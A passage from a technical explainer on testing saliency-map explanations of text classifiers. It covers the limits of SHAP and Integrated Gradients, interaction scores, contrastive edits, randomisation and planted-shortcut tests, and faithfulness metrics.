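With an empty baseline, SHAP and Integrated Gradients give both models the scores (1, 0), yet deleting "bad" changes $f$ from 1 to −1 and leaves $g$ at 1. Suppose a rule uses only the scores to test the null hypothesis that the deletion does not change the model's output. Because the scores are identical, the rule rejects this hypothesis with the same probability $\tau$ for both models. It is therefore right with probability $\tau$ for $f$ and $1 - \tau$ for $g$. Its sensitivity is at most $\tau$ and its specificity at most $1 - \tau$, so their sum is at most 1.

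The proof of the theorem produces matching scores differently, using continuous features and models without interactions. Each model behaves as required near the input, but its outputs can be changed further away, where the baseline lies. This changes the average output over the baseline and therefore, by completeness, the score, so the proof can match any local behaviour with any score. The method would fail if words could only be present or absent, because an additive model's score for a word would then equal the effect of deleting it. This is why $f$ needs its interaction term. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof does extend to discrete features with more than a few possible values.

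Deletion scores distinguish the two models, since they are (3, 2) for $f$ and (1, 0) for $g$, as expected for a question about deletion. They fail on other questions. For example, the model $3n + 2b - 4$ has the same deletion scores as $f$, but adding "bad" to an empty text raises its output by 2 and lowers that of $f$ by 2. Gradients are similarly limited. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that they reliably detect whether a model responds to a sufficiently small change in a feature, but replacing a word is not a small change.

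### What the theorem leaves standing

The theorem applies only to classes of models flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way far from it. These include neural networks but not linear models, whose scores do show what changing a feature would do. The theorem is also limited to questions about what happens when a feature changes. The scores still add up to the required total, and a user who knows more about the model than its scores may be able to rule out the misleading cases.

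A worst case also does not show how often saliency scores mislead readers about real classifiers. To investigate this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables (credit approvals, for instance) and three of images. They then checked whether the scores correctly predicted what the networks did when a feature changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. LIME and gradients sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images. None of the datasets was text, so the experiments make it credible that scores mislead readers about text classifiers too, but they do not measure how often.

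*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs models whose exact SHAP scores mislead about which features matter, and argues that the popular software, which only approximates those scores, worsens the problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) deals with correlated features and retraining. In one of its examples, a developer retrains a model 20 times with different random seeds, and SHAP ranks income first about half the time and a different feature first the other half. Even if such a ranking describes each model well, it may be a poor guide to the next retrained model.

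The best defence of saliency maps is that they are a quick way to decide where to look, since a long review has hundreds of words and a person can't test them all by hand. Some evidence suggests that the ranking helps. Ross and colleagues trained a program to change a classifier's label by rewriting parts of the text. Its edits to film reviews changed 17% of the words on average when its training used gradients to choose which words to rewrite, compared with 26% when the training chose words at random.

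In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) found a weaker effect when large language models did the editing. Pointing the editor to the highest-scored words instead of the lowest-scored ones raised its success rate by only about 1%, though it needed 11% fewer edits. In one test, random words did better than the words SHAP ranked highest. They suspected that the editors often ignored the list and rephrased whole sentences, in which case the experiment is weak evidence about the scores. The ranking seems worth using as a shortlist, but a low score doesn't prove that a word is unimportant, since "bad" would be at the bottom of the list in the "not bad" model.

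### Asking the classifier directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the question is and then running the model on changed inputs. For the spurious-feature task, the user tries $n$ random changes to the feature and concludes that the model is sensitive if any of them moves the output past a threshold. A model that ignores the feature never fails this test, so its specificity is 1. Its sensitivity is

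$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest effect worth detecting, $\delta$ is the largest change to the feature, and $L$ limits how steeply the output can rise or fall. With an effect of 0.01, changes of up to 0.05 and $L = 1$, five runs give a sensitivity of 0.92. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that may vary together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%.

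Questions about text are often much cheaper, because they name a specific edit. One run on "not" settles whether deleting "bad" changes the output. A practical procedure looks like this:

1. Turn the question into an edit and an outcome. "Does the word 'gay' matter?" becomes "Does the comment pass without the word 'gay'?"
2. Choose the words to edit. Take the top few from the saliency map, then add any word that the question names, whatever its score, and any missing word that might matter.
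3. Write edited versions that a person could plausibly have written.
4. Run the classifier on the original and on every version. Record the logits as well as the labels, since an edit can have a large effect without quite changing the label.
5. If two words may depend on each other, edit them separately and then together.
6. If none of these edits changes the label, search for one that does.

The third step matters because deleting words can leave broken sentences. In *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples*, Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2023) therefore avoid dropping words at random. They start from real texts with the opposite label and use a text generator to produce intermediate sentences that get closer and closer to the original. But the generator is another opaque model, and they found that the explanations depended heavily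 on it, so they built a second method that edits existing texts using the probabilities of short word sequences. For a single comment, a person can write the versions by hand.

Most of the questions from the start of this section now have a price. For a text of 20 words, counting only the runs after the first:

| Question | What to run | Extra runs |
|---|---|---|
| Does one given word matter? | The text without it | 1 |
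| Does any single word matter? | Every single deletion | 20 |
| Do two given words act together? | The text without each, then without both | 3 |
| Do any two words act together? | Every single and paired deletion | 210 |
| Does word order matter? | The same words in another order | 1 per order |
| What would a missing word have done? | The text with the word added | 1 per word and position |
| Which meaning of "sick" counted? | "The food made me sick" and "The food made me ill" | 2 |
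| What would produce another label? | A search for a contrastive edit | Dozens to hundreds |

If the classifier scores the "sick" version as much more positive than the "ill" version, it is probably counting "sick" as praise regardless of its meaning. Each result applies only to the edits tested.

### Scores for pairs and spans

The three extra runs for a pair of words give an interaction score:

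$$I_{ij} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}) - f(x_{\setminus j}) + f(x_{\setminus ij})$$

The last term is the output with both words removed. If the words contribute independently, the score is zero. For the "not bad" model, the score is 1 − (−2) − (−1) + 0 = 4, which is the bonus for the pair. For $g$, it is 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0. The score therefore distinguishes the two models, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients could not do.

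Checking every pair in a text of $d$ words takes $1 + d + d(d-1)/2$ runs, or about 26,600 for a 230-word review. Checking all larger groups this way is impractical, since a text of 100 words contains about 75 million groups of five. SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, avoids checking every group by assuming that only a few matter. It masks words in patterns from error-correcting codes, which are designed to recover a message from noisy data, and uses the outputs to work out which groups had large effects.

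SPEX still needs about 20,000 runs for 100 words. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this to about a tenth in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a group of words matters, its smaller subgroups usually matter too. They train a set of decision trees, which learn this kind of structure well, to imitate the model on masked texts, then read the important groups off the trees. Across four datasets, including film reviews, their method predicted the model's outputs on masked inputs about 15 to 25% better than single-feature scores did. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) rates the approach as widely applicable but notes that it has been tested on only a handful of datasets.

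Pairs of single words can also be hard to interpret. Sun gives an example from fact-checking, where a classifier compares a claim with evidence. One of the top word pairs might be "USA" and "California", which means little by itself. A pair of spans (stretches of consecutive words) is clearer, such as "the most populous county in the USA" and "Los Angeles County". One way to find such spans is to treat the word pairs as links in a network and look for clusters.

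### Minimal contrastive edits

A contrastive edit changes a text so that the classifier outputs a different, chosen label, and a minimal one changes as little as possible. Such an edit gives one example of what would change the prediction and of why the classifier chose this class and not the other. MiCE, a method by Ross and colleagues, finds these edits in two stages. It first trains a language model, the editor, to fill gaps in a text so that the result fits a given label. It then blanks out the words with the largest gradients, has the editor fill the gaps to fit the new label, and runs the classifier on the results. It tries different numbers of gaps to keep the edit small, and stops when the label changes.

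MiCE's edits changed the classifier's label for every film review in the test and for 99% of newsgroup posts. Finding one edit takes at most 420 classifier runs over up to three rounds, with 60 in the first round and 180 in each of the others. The search took about 15 seconds per film review on average. After noticing the "7/10" case, Ross and colleagues looked at 902 of the smallest edits and found that MiCE replaced ratings far more often than their frequency would predict. The classifier had apparently learned to use the rating as a shortcut, sometimes regardless of the rest of the review.

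A general-purpose language model can do the editing without special training. *FitCF* (2025) gives the model a list of high-scoring words and asks for minimal changes that would alter the label. Wang and colleagues add a loop in which the classifier checks each attempt and, if the label hasn't changed, the editor tries again with feedback. Each attempt needs only one classifier run, plus the computation for the editor. With their largest editor and written feedback, the loop changed the labels of nearly all film reviews and 90% of news articles, but it succeeded only 57 to 68% of the time when the task was to judge how two sentences were related. The edited news articles often differed so much from the originals that a changed label didn't show which edit was responsible.

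Neither method guarantees the smallest possible edit, and there may be several good ones. When Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with people's edits to the same reviews, MiCE had changed only about 30% of the words that people changed. A user can at least check for unnecessary changes by undoing them. If an edit changed three words, there are six ways to keep some of the changes but not all, so six more runs of the classifier will show whether fewer of these changes would have been enough.

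## How saliency maps fail, and how to test one

A saliency map of a real classifier can look right and still be wrong, and there is no formula to check it against, as there was in the "not bad" example. So researchers create cases where they already know part of the answer. They scramble the classifier's weights, train it on meaningless labels, or plant a word that decides the label, then check whether the map fits what they know.

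### Maps of untrained classifiers

Training makes a sentiment classifier respond to sentiment, so a saliency map that describes the classifier should change if random numbers replace the trained weights. The randomisation test checks whether it does. Julius Adebayo and colleagues ran such a test on image classifiers in 2018. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false discoveries in the field, they showed that saliency maps can still look plausible after the weights are randomised.

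Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, applied the test to text and counted tokens instead of judging by eye. They trained classifiers built on BERT and three of its relatives, language models that many text classifiers start from. There were four datasets, ranging from financial headlines to full film reviews. For each text they took the top-scoring quarter of the tokens from two maps, $A$ and $B$, and measured the overlap:

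$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two quarters picked at random would overlap by about 14%. To see what a good overlap would be, Zafar and colleagues also trained a second copy of each classifier from a different random start. The two copies gave most texts the same label, so their maps should overlap a lot. Both should overlap much less with the map of a classifier with an untrained head.

| Method | Overlap between two trained copies | Overlap between trained and untrained |
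|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input) | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56% | 50% |
| Kernel SHAP | 65% | 29% |

The gradient map of a trained classifier was as close to the map of an untrained one as to the map of another trained copy. Only SHAP clearly separated the two cases, with one exception among the 16 combinations of model and dataset. For RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on full film reviews, the SHAP maps of the trained copies overlapped by 50%, while the overlap with the untrained model's map was 85%.

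The test was mild, though. Zafar and colleagues randomised only the classifier head, so the layers below kept their trained weights, and the gradients may still have partly reflected what those layers had learned. For the gradient methods they also used the norm, which has no sign, so a word that switched from counting for the label to counting against it could have kept its rank.

They also report a second result as a failure, which is more debatable. With an untrained head, deleting words in the order of their scores changed the label sooner than deleting them at random. On short film-review sentences, SHAP's order needed only about half as many deletions as a random one. That is a good reason to run the same comparison before relying on a good deletion result. But an untrained network's output still depends on some words more than others, so an accurate method should find those words.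 A map that stays the same when the network changes does count against a method.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) describes a stricter version of the test that randomises a BERT sentiment classifier layer by layer, starting at the top. Another stricter version retrains the classifier on shuffled labels, which breaks the link between words and sentiment but still gives the saliency method a trained network to explain.

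Randomisation can also expose a fault in how a method removes words. *Double Trouble* (2021) compares plain deletion with a method that substitutes words suggested by a language model. Randomising the classifier changed the deletion scores for film-review sentences by 0.46 on average and the substitution scores by 0.31. The substitution scores probably changed less because the language model stays trained when the classifier doesn't, so part of each score reflects the language model instead of the classifier.

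*The Dead Salmons* takes its name from an experiment in 2009, in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis made a great many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that people who explain neural networks need a similar warning, and it turns the randomisation test into a significance test. The user picks a statistic $T$ that measures how well an explanation fits the trained network, then computes the same statistic for $B$ randomised networks:

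$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 randomised networks, none of which does as well as the trained one, $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper's own experiments test probes rather than saliency maps. Probes are small classifiers trained to predict a property, such as sentiment, from a network's internal numbers. At every layer, probes on a trained BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but so did probes on 100 randomised BERTs. The significance test found no significant difference between the trained network and the random ones at any layer. Different words produce different numbers even in a random network, which is apparently enough for a probe to detect some sentiment.

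For saliency maps, the paper suggests $T$ could be the correlation between the scores and the measured effects of changing the features. That choice would reject some accurate methods. Deletion scores match the effects of deletion perfectly in every network, trained or random, so $p$ would always be 1. The overlap that Zafar and colleagues measured is a better statistic for maps, because it falls when training changes the map.

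### Favourite words and positions

A method may also give higher scores to certain words or positions in the text, whatever the classifier has learned. To test for this, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, gave classifiers a task with nothing to learn. They generated texts of 20 tokens each and labelled them at random. Some texts were made of full stops and commas in random order, some of "table", "the" and full stops, and some of assorted punctuation marks. They trained BERT and its successor ModernBERT on 8,000 such texts, ten times each with different random starts, and the classifiers did no better than chance. They then recorded which token each of six scoring methods ranked first in each of 1,000 new texts.

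If position had no effect, the top token would fall on each of the 20 positions equally often. Kamp and colleagues measured the departure from this with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. On the texts made of full stops and commas, the distances for BERT and ModernBERT respectively were 0.53 and 0.66 for the plain gradient, 0.23 and 0.07 for LIME, and 0.31 and 0.34 for Integrated Gradients multiplied by the input. With the plain gradient on ModernBERT, the top token was most often at the start of the text.

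Averaged over the methods, the newer model, ModernBERT, had less position bias than BERT on two of the three kinds of text and the same on the third, but more word bias on all three. On the assorted punctuation marks, its position distance was 0.06, against 0.30 for BERT, while its word distance was 0.29, against 0.19.

At least some of the methods add a bias of their own. Kamp and colleagues point out that if the classifier were the only source of these preferences, all six methods would show the same one, and they don't. The classifier may still contribute. Even if it failed to learn its task, it can react more strongly to the first token than to the tenth, and then a map that favours the first token is correct. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gradient's 0.66 comes from the method and how much from the model. Kamp and colleagues also found that the method whose choice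 of positions differed most from the others was always the one furthest from an even spread. For choices of words, this held in four cases out of six.

In their second experiment, the classifiers learned almost perfectly to decide whether a text states that one thing causes another. Each text had three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, which appeared in all six orders. Every sentence was therefore first, second and last equally often, so the top word should have fallen in each position equally often too. In BERT's maps it fell too often in the last sentence, particularly in texts without any causal statement. With ModernBERT, the distances on those texts were only 0.01 to 0.03. On causal texts they ranged from 0.01 for LIME to 0.11 for a version of SHAP. Biases this small would rarely make a single map misleading, but they could mislead someone who counts highlights over thousands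 of texts.

A reader can easily repeat the experiment by taking a few hundred texts whose sentences can be reordered without changing the meaning, arranging each text's sentences in every order, and counting how often the word with the highest saliency score appears in each position.

### When methods disagree, and when they agree

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues scored one film-review sentence with four saliency methods. The token "eastwood" scored highest under the gradient norm, lowest under gradient times input and LIME, and in the middle under Integrated Gradients. A developer checking whether the classifier used actors' names would have found support for either answer, depending on the method.

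Researchers measure disagreement between methods by the overlap between their top few tokens, as above, or by rank correlation over all tokens. Overlap is closer to what readers see, since most interfaces display only the highest scores. Neither measure shows which method is wrong. Two methods can both be right if they disagree because they make different comparisons, as deletion and Shapley values did for "not bad".

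Disagreement between retrained copies of a classifier has to be interpreted differently. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) reports that the explanations of a news classifier depended on the random elements of its training. A follow-up, *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026), describes a careful way to measure this. It trains 200 copies from different random starts, keeps those that are equally accurate, keeps only the texts that they all label alike, and compares the scores from a deterministic explanation method. Any remaining differences come from the classifiers. The copies may reach the same label in different ways, and each map may faithfully describe its own copy. If so, the mistake is to present one copy's map as *the* reason for the label.

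Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether agreement between saliency methods is a reason to trust them. They used GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences, and scored the model's internal features rather than words. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a much longer list, mostly zeros, in which each entry is supposed to stand for something recognisable. They narrowed 32,768 features down to 116, trained a small neural network to predict sentiment from those, and explained its predictions with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input.

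The three methods largely agreed about which features mattered, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed then raised each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how far this moved the model towards "wonderful" and away from "awful". The correlation between the size of a feature's score and the size of its effect was 0.28 for both SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and 0.20 for gradient times input, which was not statistically significant. The scores did not predict whether raising a feature would move the model towards "wonderful" or towards "awful", with correlations between −0.16 and −0.03.

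Some of that gap is due to the experiment's design. The scores explain the small network, but the effects come from GPT-2, which may use the features differently. The experiment also covers only one model, one layer and one task. But the point about agreement doesn't depend on the exact figures. Xie and Al-Moubayed ran a second version in which the small network was a weighted sum. This makes the three methods algebraically identical, so they would agree perfectly whatever GPT-2 did with the features. Methods that calculate scores from the same quantities can make the same errors, so three similar maps may be no stronger evidence than one.

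In a further test, they edited sentences and checked whether the scores picked out the features that had changed. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment, a changed feature outranked an unchanged one 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they deleted the only sentiment word in a sentence, the figure was 52%.

### Planting a shortcut

The most direct way to know the right answer is to build it in. Bastings and colleagues add new tokens to a dataset and let them decide the label, so that a faithful map has to put those tokens at the top. They used three kinds of shortcut:

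- A single token decides the label. Texts with the token "#0" are negative and texts with "#1" are positive.
- The same tokens count only if a third special token is also in the text.
- Both tokens are present, and the one that comes first decides the label.

The planted examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two shortcuts that need more than one token, Bastings and colleagues also inserted single special tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone did not predict the label.

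Before testing any map, they checked that the classifier used the shortcut. On test texts where only the shortcut indicated the label, classifiers trained on the mixed data were almost always right, while those trained on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by less than one percentage point, so a developer looking only at the usual test results would not have noticed the shortcut.

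The score for a method is its precision, the share of the top $k$ tokens that belong to the shortcut, where $k$ is 1 for the single token and 2 for the others. Averaged over three datasets (two of film reviews and one of toxic comments) and all three shortcuts, the figures for two types of network are:

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, norm | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Gradient × input | 0.44 | 0.82 |
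| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.83 | 0.85 |

An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text token by token. The best method for BERT was the worst for the LSTM, so a method recommended for one network may work badly on another. Small changes to a method also matter. Averaging the numbers in BERT's gradient instead of taking their norm lowered the precision from 0.98 to 0.42. Replacing the zero baseline with BERT's mask token, which stands for a hidden word, raised the precision of Integrated Gradients from 0.44 to 0.65. Methods that found simple shortcuts did not always find harder ones. For the LSTM, gradient times input found every single-token shortcut, but on long film reviews its precision fell to 0.35 when the token worked as a shortcut only alongside other tokens.

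The gradient's norm finds nearly every planted token in BERT, although its maps hardly changed in the randomisation test when the head was untrained. These results are compatible. A planted token completely dominates the decision, and it always determined the label in training. A method can find such a token and still give a generic map of a text in which many words matter a little. Because planted tokens of this kind are an easy case, failing to find them is more informative than finding them.

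Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used a less conspicuous shortcut. They planted actors' names in film reviews, so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones, and trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews. Names in about 0.3% of the training reviews were enough to lower the model's accuracy. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when they mentioned the actor from the negative training reviews, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% when they mentioned the actor from the positive ones.

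They then put either the "bad" actor's name or a random name into the same 1,000 positive reviews, to see whether the scores distinguished the two. LIME did this better than Integrated Gradients. Their new method, Head-based Token Attribution, matched LIME on one measure and beat it on another. It needs one run of the model per text, while LIME used 3,000. It traces the output of a few influential attention heads, the units that compute attention weights, back to the tokens. Eshuijs and colleagues designed it after seeing how GPT-2 processed these same names, so the test favored it, and they say that other shortcuts may work differently.

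A planted shortcut tests whether a method finds what the tester already knows to look for. It is harder for a developer who suspects nothing to notice one odd word among many. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) mention a study of hate-speech detection in which explanations could flag individual biased predictions but were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models.

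### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Planting a shortcut means retraining the classifier. Two cheaper measures use the classifier as it is, and Sarpong and Commey credit their standard form to Jay DeYoung and colleagues (2020). Comprehensiveness is the fall in the probability of the predicted label when the top-scoring words are removed. Sufficiency is the fall when only those words are kept:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\text{full text}) - p(\text{text without the top words})$$

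$$\text{sufficiency} = p(\text{full text}) - p(\text{top words only})$$

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.92 probability of being negative. Removing the three words with the highest saliency scores lowers the probability to 0.35, so the comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.35 = 0.57. Keeping only those three words gives a probability of 0.88, so the sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04. A faithful map should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Here the classifier's confidence depended heavily on the three words, which were almost enough to produce it by themselves.

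The figures need a baseline. If removing three random words also cut the probability by half, 0.57 would be weak evidence for the map. The number of words removed matters too, because removing more usually lowers the probability further. Atanasova and colleagues avoid choosing a number by masking tokens in order of their scores, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, and measuring the area under the curve of the classifier's performance.

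Redundant words can give a correct map a low comprehensiveness score. Suppose a review contains "dull", "boring", "tedious" and "lifeless", and any one of them is enough for a negative label. Removing the three words the map ranks highest then barely changes the prediction, so comprehensiveness is close to zero. Zafar and colleagues suspect that such redundancy is one reason their maps were so unstable.

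Both measures are also useless for a classifier that has learned nothing. Kamp and colleagues computed them for their texts of random punctuation, where the plain gradient had a strong bias, and all six methods scored between −0.07 and 0.01 on both. A sufficiency of zero normally suggests a faithful map, but here the scores were near zero because the classifiers were guessing and gave much the same probability whatever the text contained.

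An auditor also can't assume that a change in these measures means a classifier has become fairer or less fair. El Kacemi and colleagues trained a classifier of human-rights judgments to rely less on stereotypes. The sufficiency of its SHAP scores got worse in all five training runs, while its accuracy and its treatment of different groups stayed about the same. Training with shuffled word pairs, which had nothing to do with stereotypes, had the same effect.

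Checking that the scores add up to the right total is no substitute for these measures, because, as Sarpong and Commey point out, methods with the completeness property pass that check automatically.

### Text unlike anything in the training data

The probability of 0.88 in the example is the classifier's output for a three-word text, but the classifier was trained on whole reviews. Its output for such a fragment may reflect the strangeness of the input as much as the importance of the words. The 0.35 has the same problem, since some of the fall may come from gaps in the sentences, and the figure doesn't separate that part from the rest.

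Shi Feng and colleagues illustrated the problem in 2018 with input reduction, a procedure that repeatedly removes the least important word and reruns the model as long as the prediction stays the same. According to Atanasova and colleagues, Feng's group found that models stay confident after losing most of the input, even when the few remaining words look like nonsense to a person. Those words would score very well on sufficiency, but a confident label for two or three stray words doesn't show that the same words produced the label for the full text.

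Input reduction is a useful check on the classifier before anyone measures a map's sufficiency. If the classifier keeps its label and confidence on fragments that no reader could classify, a low sufficiency score is not evidence that the map is good.

How strange the input looks depends partly on what replaces the missing words. Bastings and colleagues tested LIME on film-review sentences where the planted token counted only when another token was also present. Replacing words with BERT's unknown-word token gave a precision of 0.88, and using its mask token gave 0.62. They suspected the gap arose because fine-tuning had included the unknown-word token but not the mask token. Erasing the words gave worse results on average than either replacement.

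Zhixue Zhao and Boxuan Shan proposed a softer kind of removal in 2024, which Huang and Chan describe. It treats the scores as probabilities, so every score counts, including those outside the top three. To measure sufficiency, a program keeps each token at random with a probability equal to its score and sets the embeddings of the others to zero. To measure comprehensiveness, it removes each token with that probability instead. Both measures compare the change in the model's output probabilities with the change when every embedding is zero.

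Huang and Chan noticed that this rewards methods for giving high scores in general. Suppose one method gives four words the scores 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04. The order is the same, but on average the first method keeps 2 words out of 4 and the second only 1.2. The first will probably seem to have better sufficiency merely because more of the text is left. Their remedy is to fix the share of text to keep, $\pi$, and to raise each method's scores to whatever power $\alpha$ produces that share:

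$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $m$ is the number of tokens. For a share of 0.3, $\alpha$ is 2 for the first method and 1 for the second. Squaring the first method's scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 gives the second method's scores, so the two now get the same result, as they should. Huang and Chan repeat this for shares from 0 to 1 and compare the curves. They also offer a version that fixes the attention weights at their values for the full text, so that a missing word cannot change the attention among the remaining words.

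The correction makes the comparison fairer because every method is now tested with the same amount of damage to the text. But a review with a third of its embeddings set to zero is still unlike anything the model was trained on.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, address this problem during training. Their company, Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, to restore random tokens hidden in its training texts. Masked words are therefore normal input for this model, so masking one to produce an explanation should disrupt its predictions much less. This doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing classifier, for whom the best option is still the realistic edit from the previous section.

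### Why there is no ranking of methods

With so many tests, it seems reasonable to ask which method is the most faithful. Atanasova and colleagues answered in 2020 that gradient-based methods did best overall. But they counted more than faithfulness. Their criteria also included agreement with words that people had highlighted, which is a matter of plausibility. Other tests have produced other winners:

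| Test | Network | Strongest | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest deletions until the label changes (Zafar and colleagues) | BERT and relatives | SHAP | Gradient |
| Change in the map with an untrained head (Zafar and colleagues) | BERT and relatives | SHAP | Gradient |
| Planted tokens (Bastings and colleagues) | BERT | Gradient, norm | Integrated Gradients, with some baselines |
| Planted tokens (Bastings and colleagues) | LSTM | Integrated Gradients | Gradient, average |
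| Planted actors' names (Eshuijs and colleagues) | GPT-2 | Head-based Token Attribution, then LIME | Integrated Gradients |
| Even spread over positions (Kamp and colleagues) | BERT and ModernBERT | No clear winner | Gradient |

Some of these results arise because the test resembles the method. SHAP computes its scores by masking words, so a test that masks words suits it. When tokens were removed from full film reviews in SHAP's order, BERT's label changed after 10% of them were gone, compared with 39% for Integrated Gradients, 46% for the gradient and 58% for a random order. SHAP is therefore good at predicting the effect of masking, but the test doesn't measure whether it would be as good at predicting the effect of a natural edit.

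The newest comparison is also inconclusive. Huang and Chan tested methods on two large language models, Llama and Mistral. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, did well on their version of comprehensiveness, but no method dominated on their version of sufficiency.

In practice, it helps to choose the test before the method. The gradient's norm is a good choice for a developer looking for single words that decide a label in a BERT classifier, and it takes little compute, though its results elsewhere are poor. SHAP or plain deletion makes more sense for finding the words whose removal would most change a classifier's output.

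### A short test sequence

Somebody who intends to rely on saliency maps of a particular classifier can run the following checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. For a sample of texts, compute comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the top few words, and again for several random choices of the same number of words. Reject the method if it doesn't clearly beat the random choices.
2. Run input reduction on the same texts. If the classifier stays confident about meaningless scraps, ignore the sufficiency figures.
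3. Count how often each word and each position comes first over several hundred texts. If the first token or the full stop keeps winning, reorder the sentences and count again.
4. Randomise the classifier head, then all the weights, and recompute the maps. Compare the overlap of the top words with the overlap between two trained copies.
5. Plant a shortcut of the kind that would do harm, retrain, confirm that the classifier uses it, and measure how often the method puts it on top.
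6. For decisions that matter, make natural edits to the highest-scoring words and run the classifier on the results.

The fourth and fifth checks require access to the weights or the training, so users of a language model that a company offers only as an online service can run just the other four. All the checks also assume an honest developer, since a developer can train a model so that its maps mislead.

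Suppose a team worries that its toxicity classifier reacts to single words like "gay". It plants a harmless word as a shortcut, its scoring method ranks that word highest in 97 of 100 test comments, and the other checks find no problems. The team can then use the method to look for suspicious words in this classifier's decisions, with some confidence that it would highlight any single word that decides the label by itself. It can't assume the same for a pair of words, a weaker shortcut, or a later classifier that uses a different network. Even after the method passes the tests, the limits of correct scores still apply, and people may misread the highlights.

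## Turning saliency scores into sentences

A saliency map gives its reader a number or a shade of colour for every word, including the many that hardly matter. Verbalised saliency replaces the map with a sentence or two. A person or program must choose which scores to mention and then how to word them, and either step can introduce errors. Feldhus and colleagues, who define the task this way, therefore judge the sentences by explainer-faithfulness, which requires them to report the map correctly, whether or not the map is right about the classifier. The sentences fail this standard if they cite a word that isn't in the text or present a word that counted against the label as a reason for it.

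### Choosing what to mention

Nobody would read a sentence for each of the hundreds of scores in a long review, so a translator has to drop most of them. Coverage measures how much of the map is left:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} |s_i|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of word $i$, $n$ is the number of words in the text, and $M$ is the set of words that the explanation mentions. Take a shortened version of the parking comment, with made-up scores for the label "toxic":

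My (0.10) gay (0.40) neighbours (−0.15) are (0.10) idiots (0.25)

The absolute scores add up to 1, so an explanation that names "gay" and "idiots" has a coverage of 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. One that names "idiots" and "neighbours" has a coverage of 0.40.

In their experiments, Feldhus and colleagues counted only the positive scores. This leaves "neighbours" out of the total, so a sentence that names "gay" and "idiots" has a coverage of 0.65 / 0.85 = 0.76. Coverage figures therefore need to be reported with the definition used.

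High coverage is harder to reach when many words share the total saliency. Feldhus and colleagues limited their study to texts of at most 80 tokens and left out those with coverage below 15%. For a text with coverage that low, an accurate sentence about the most important words could still leave out more than 85% of the total saliency. *NEURON* (2026) reports that its written explanations of clinical predictions covered 94% of the total SHAP score, but those explanations described clinical factors, not the words of a text.

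### Filling a template

The simplest way to choose words is to take the few with the highest scores. This gives the highest coverage for a given number of words, but often produces a list of fragments, such as "waste" and "time". Feldhus and colleagues search for phrases as well. Their program slides a window along the text and tries different selections of the words inside it. One version accepts only consecutive words, and another allows gaps. One of their two scoring rules keeps a selection if its average score per word is above a threshold based on the highest scores in the text.

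Suppose the threshold is 0.40 and a review contains the words "a complete waste of time", with scores of 0.02, 0.45, 0.70, 0.15 and 0.40. Among the three-word spans, "a complete waste" averages 0.39 and fails, while "complete waste of" averages 0.43 and "waste of time" 0.42, so both pass. The program joins neighbouring selections into "complete waste of time". Including "of" adds little coverage, but it turns three separate words into a phrase. The program then ranks the phrases by coverage, keeps the best and inserts them into a ready-made sentence, such as "The phrase 'complete waste of time' was most important for this prediction."

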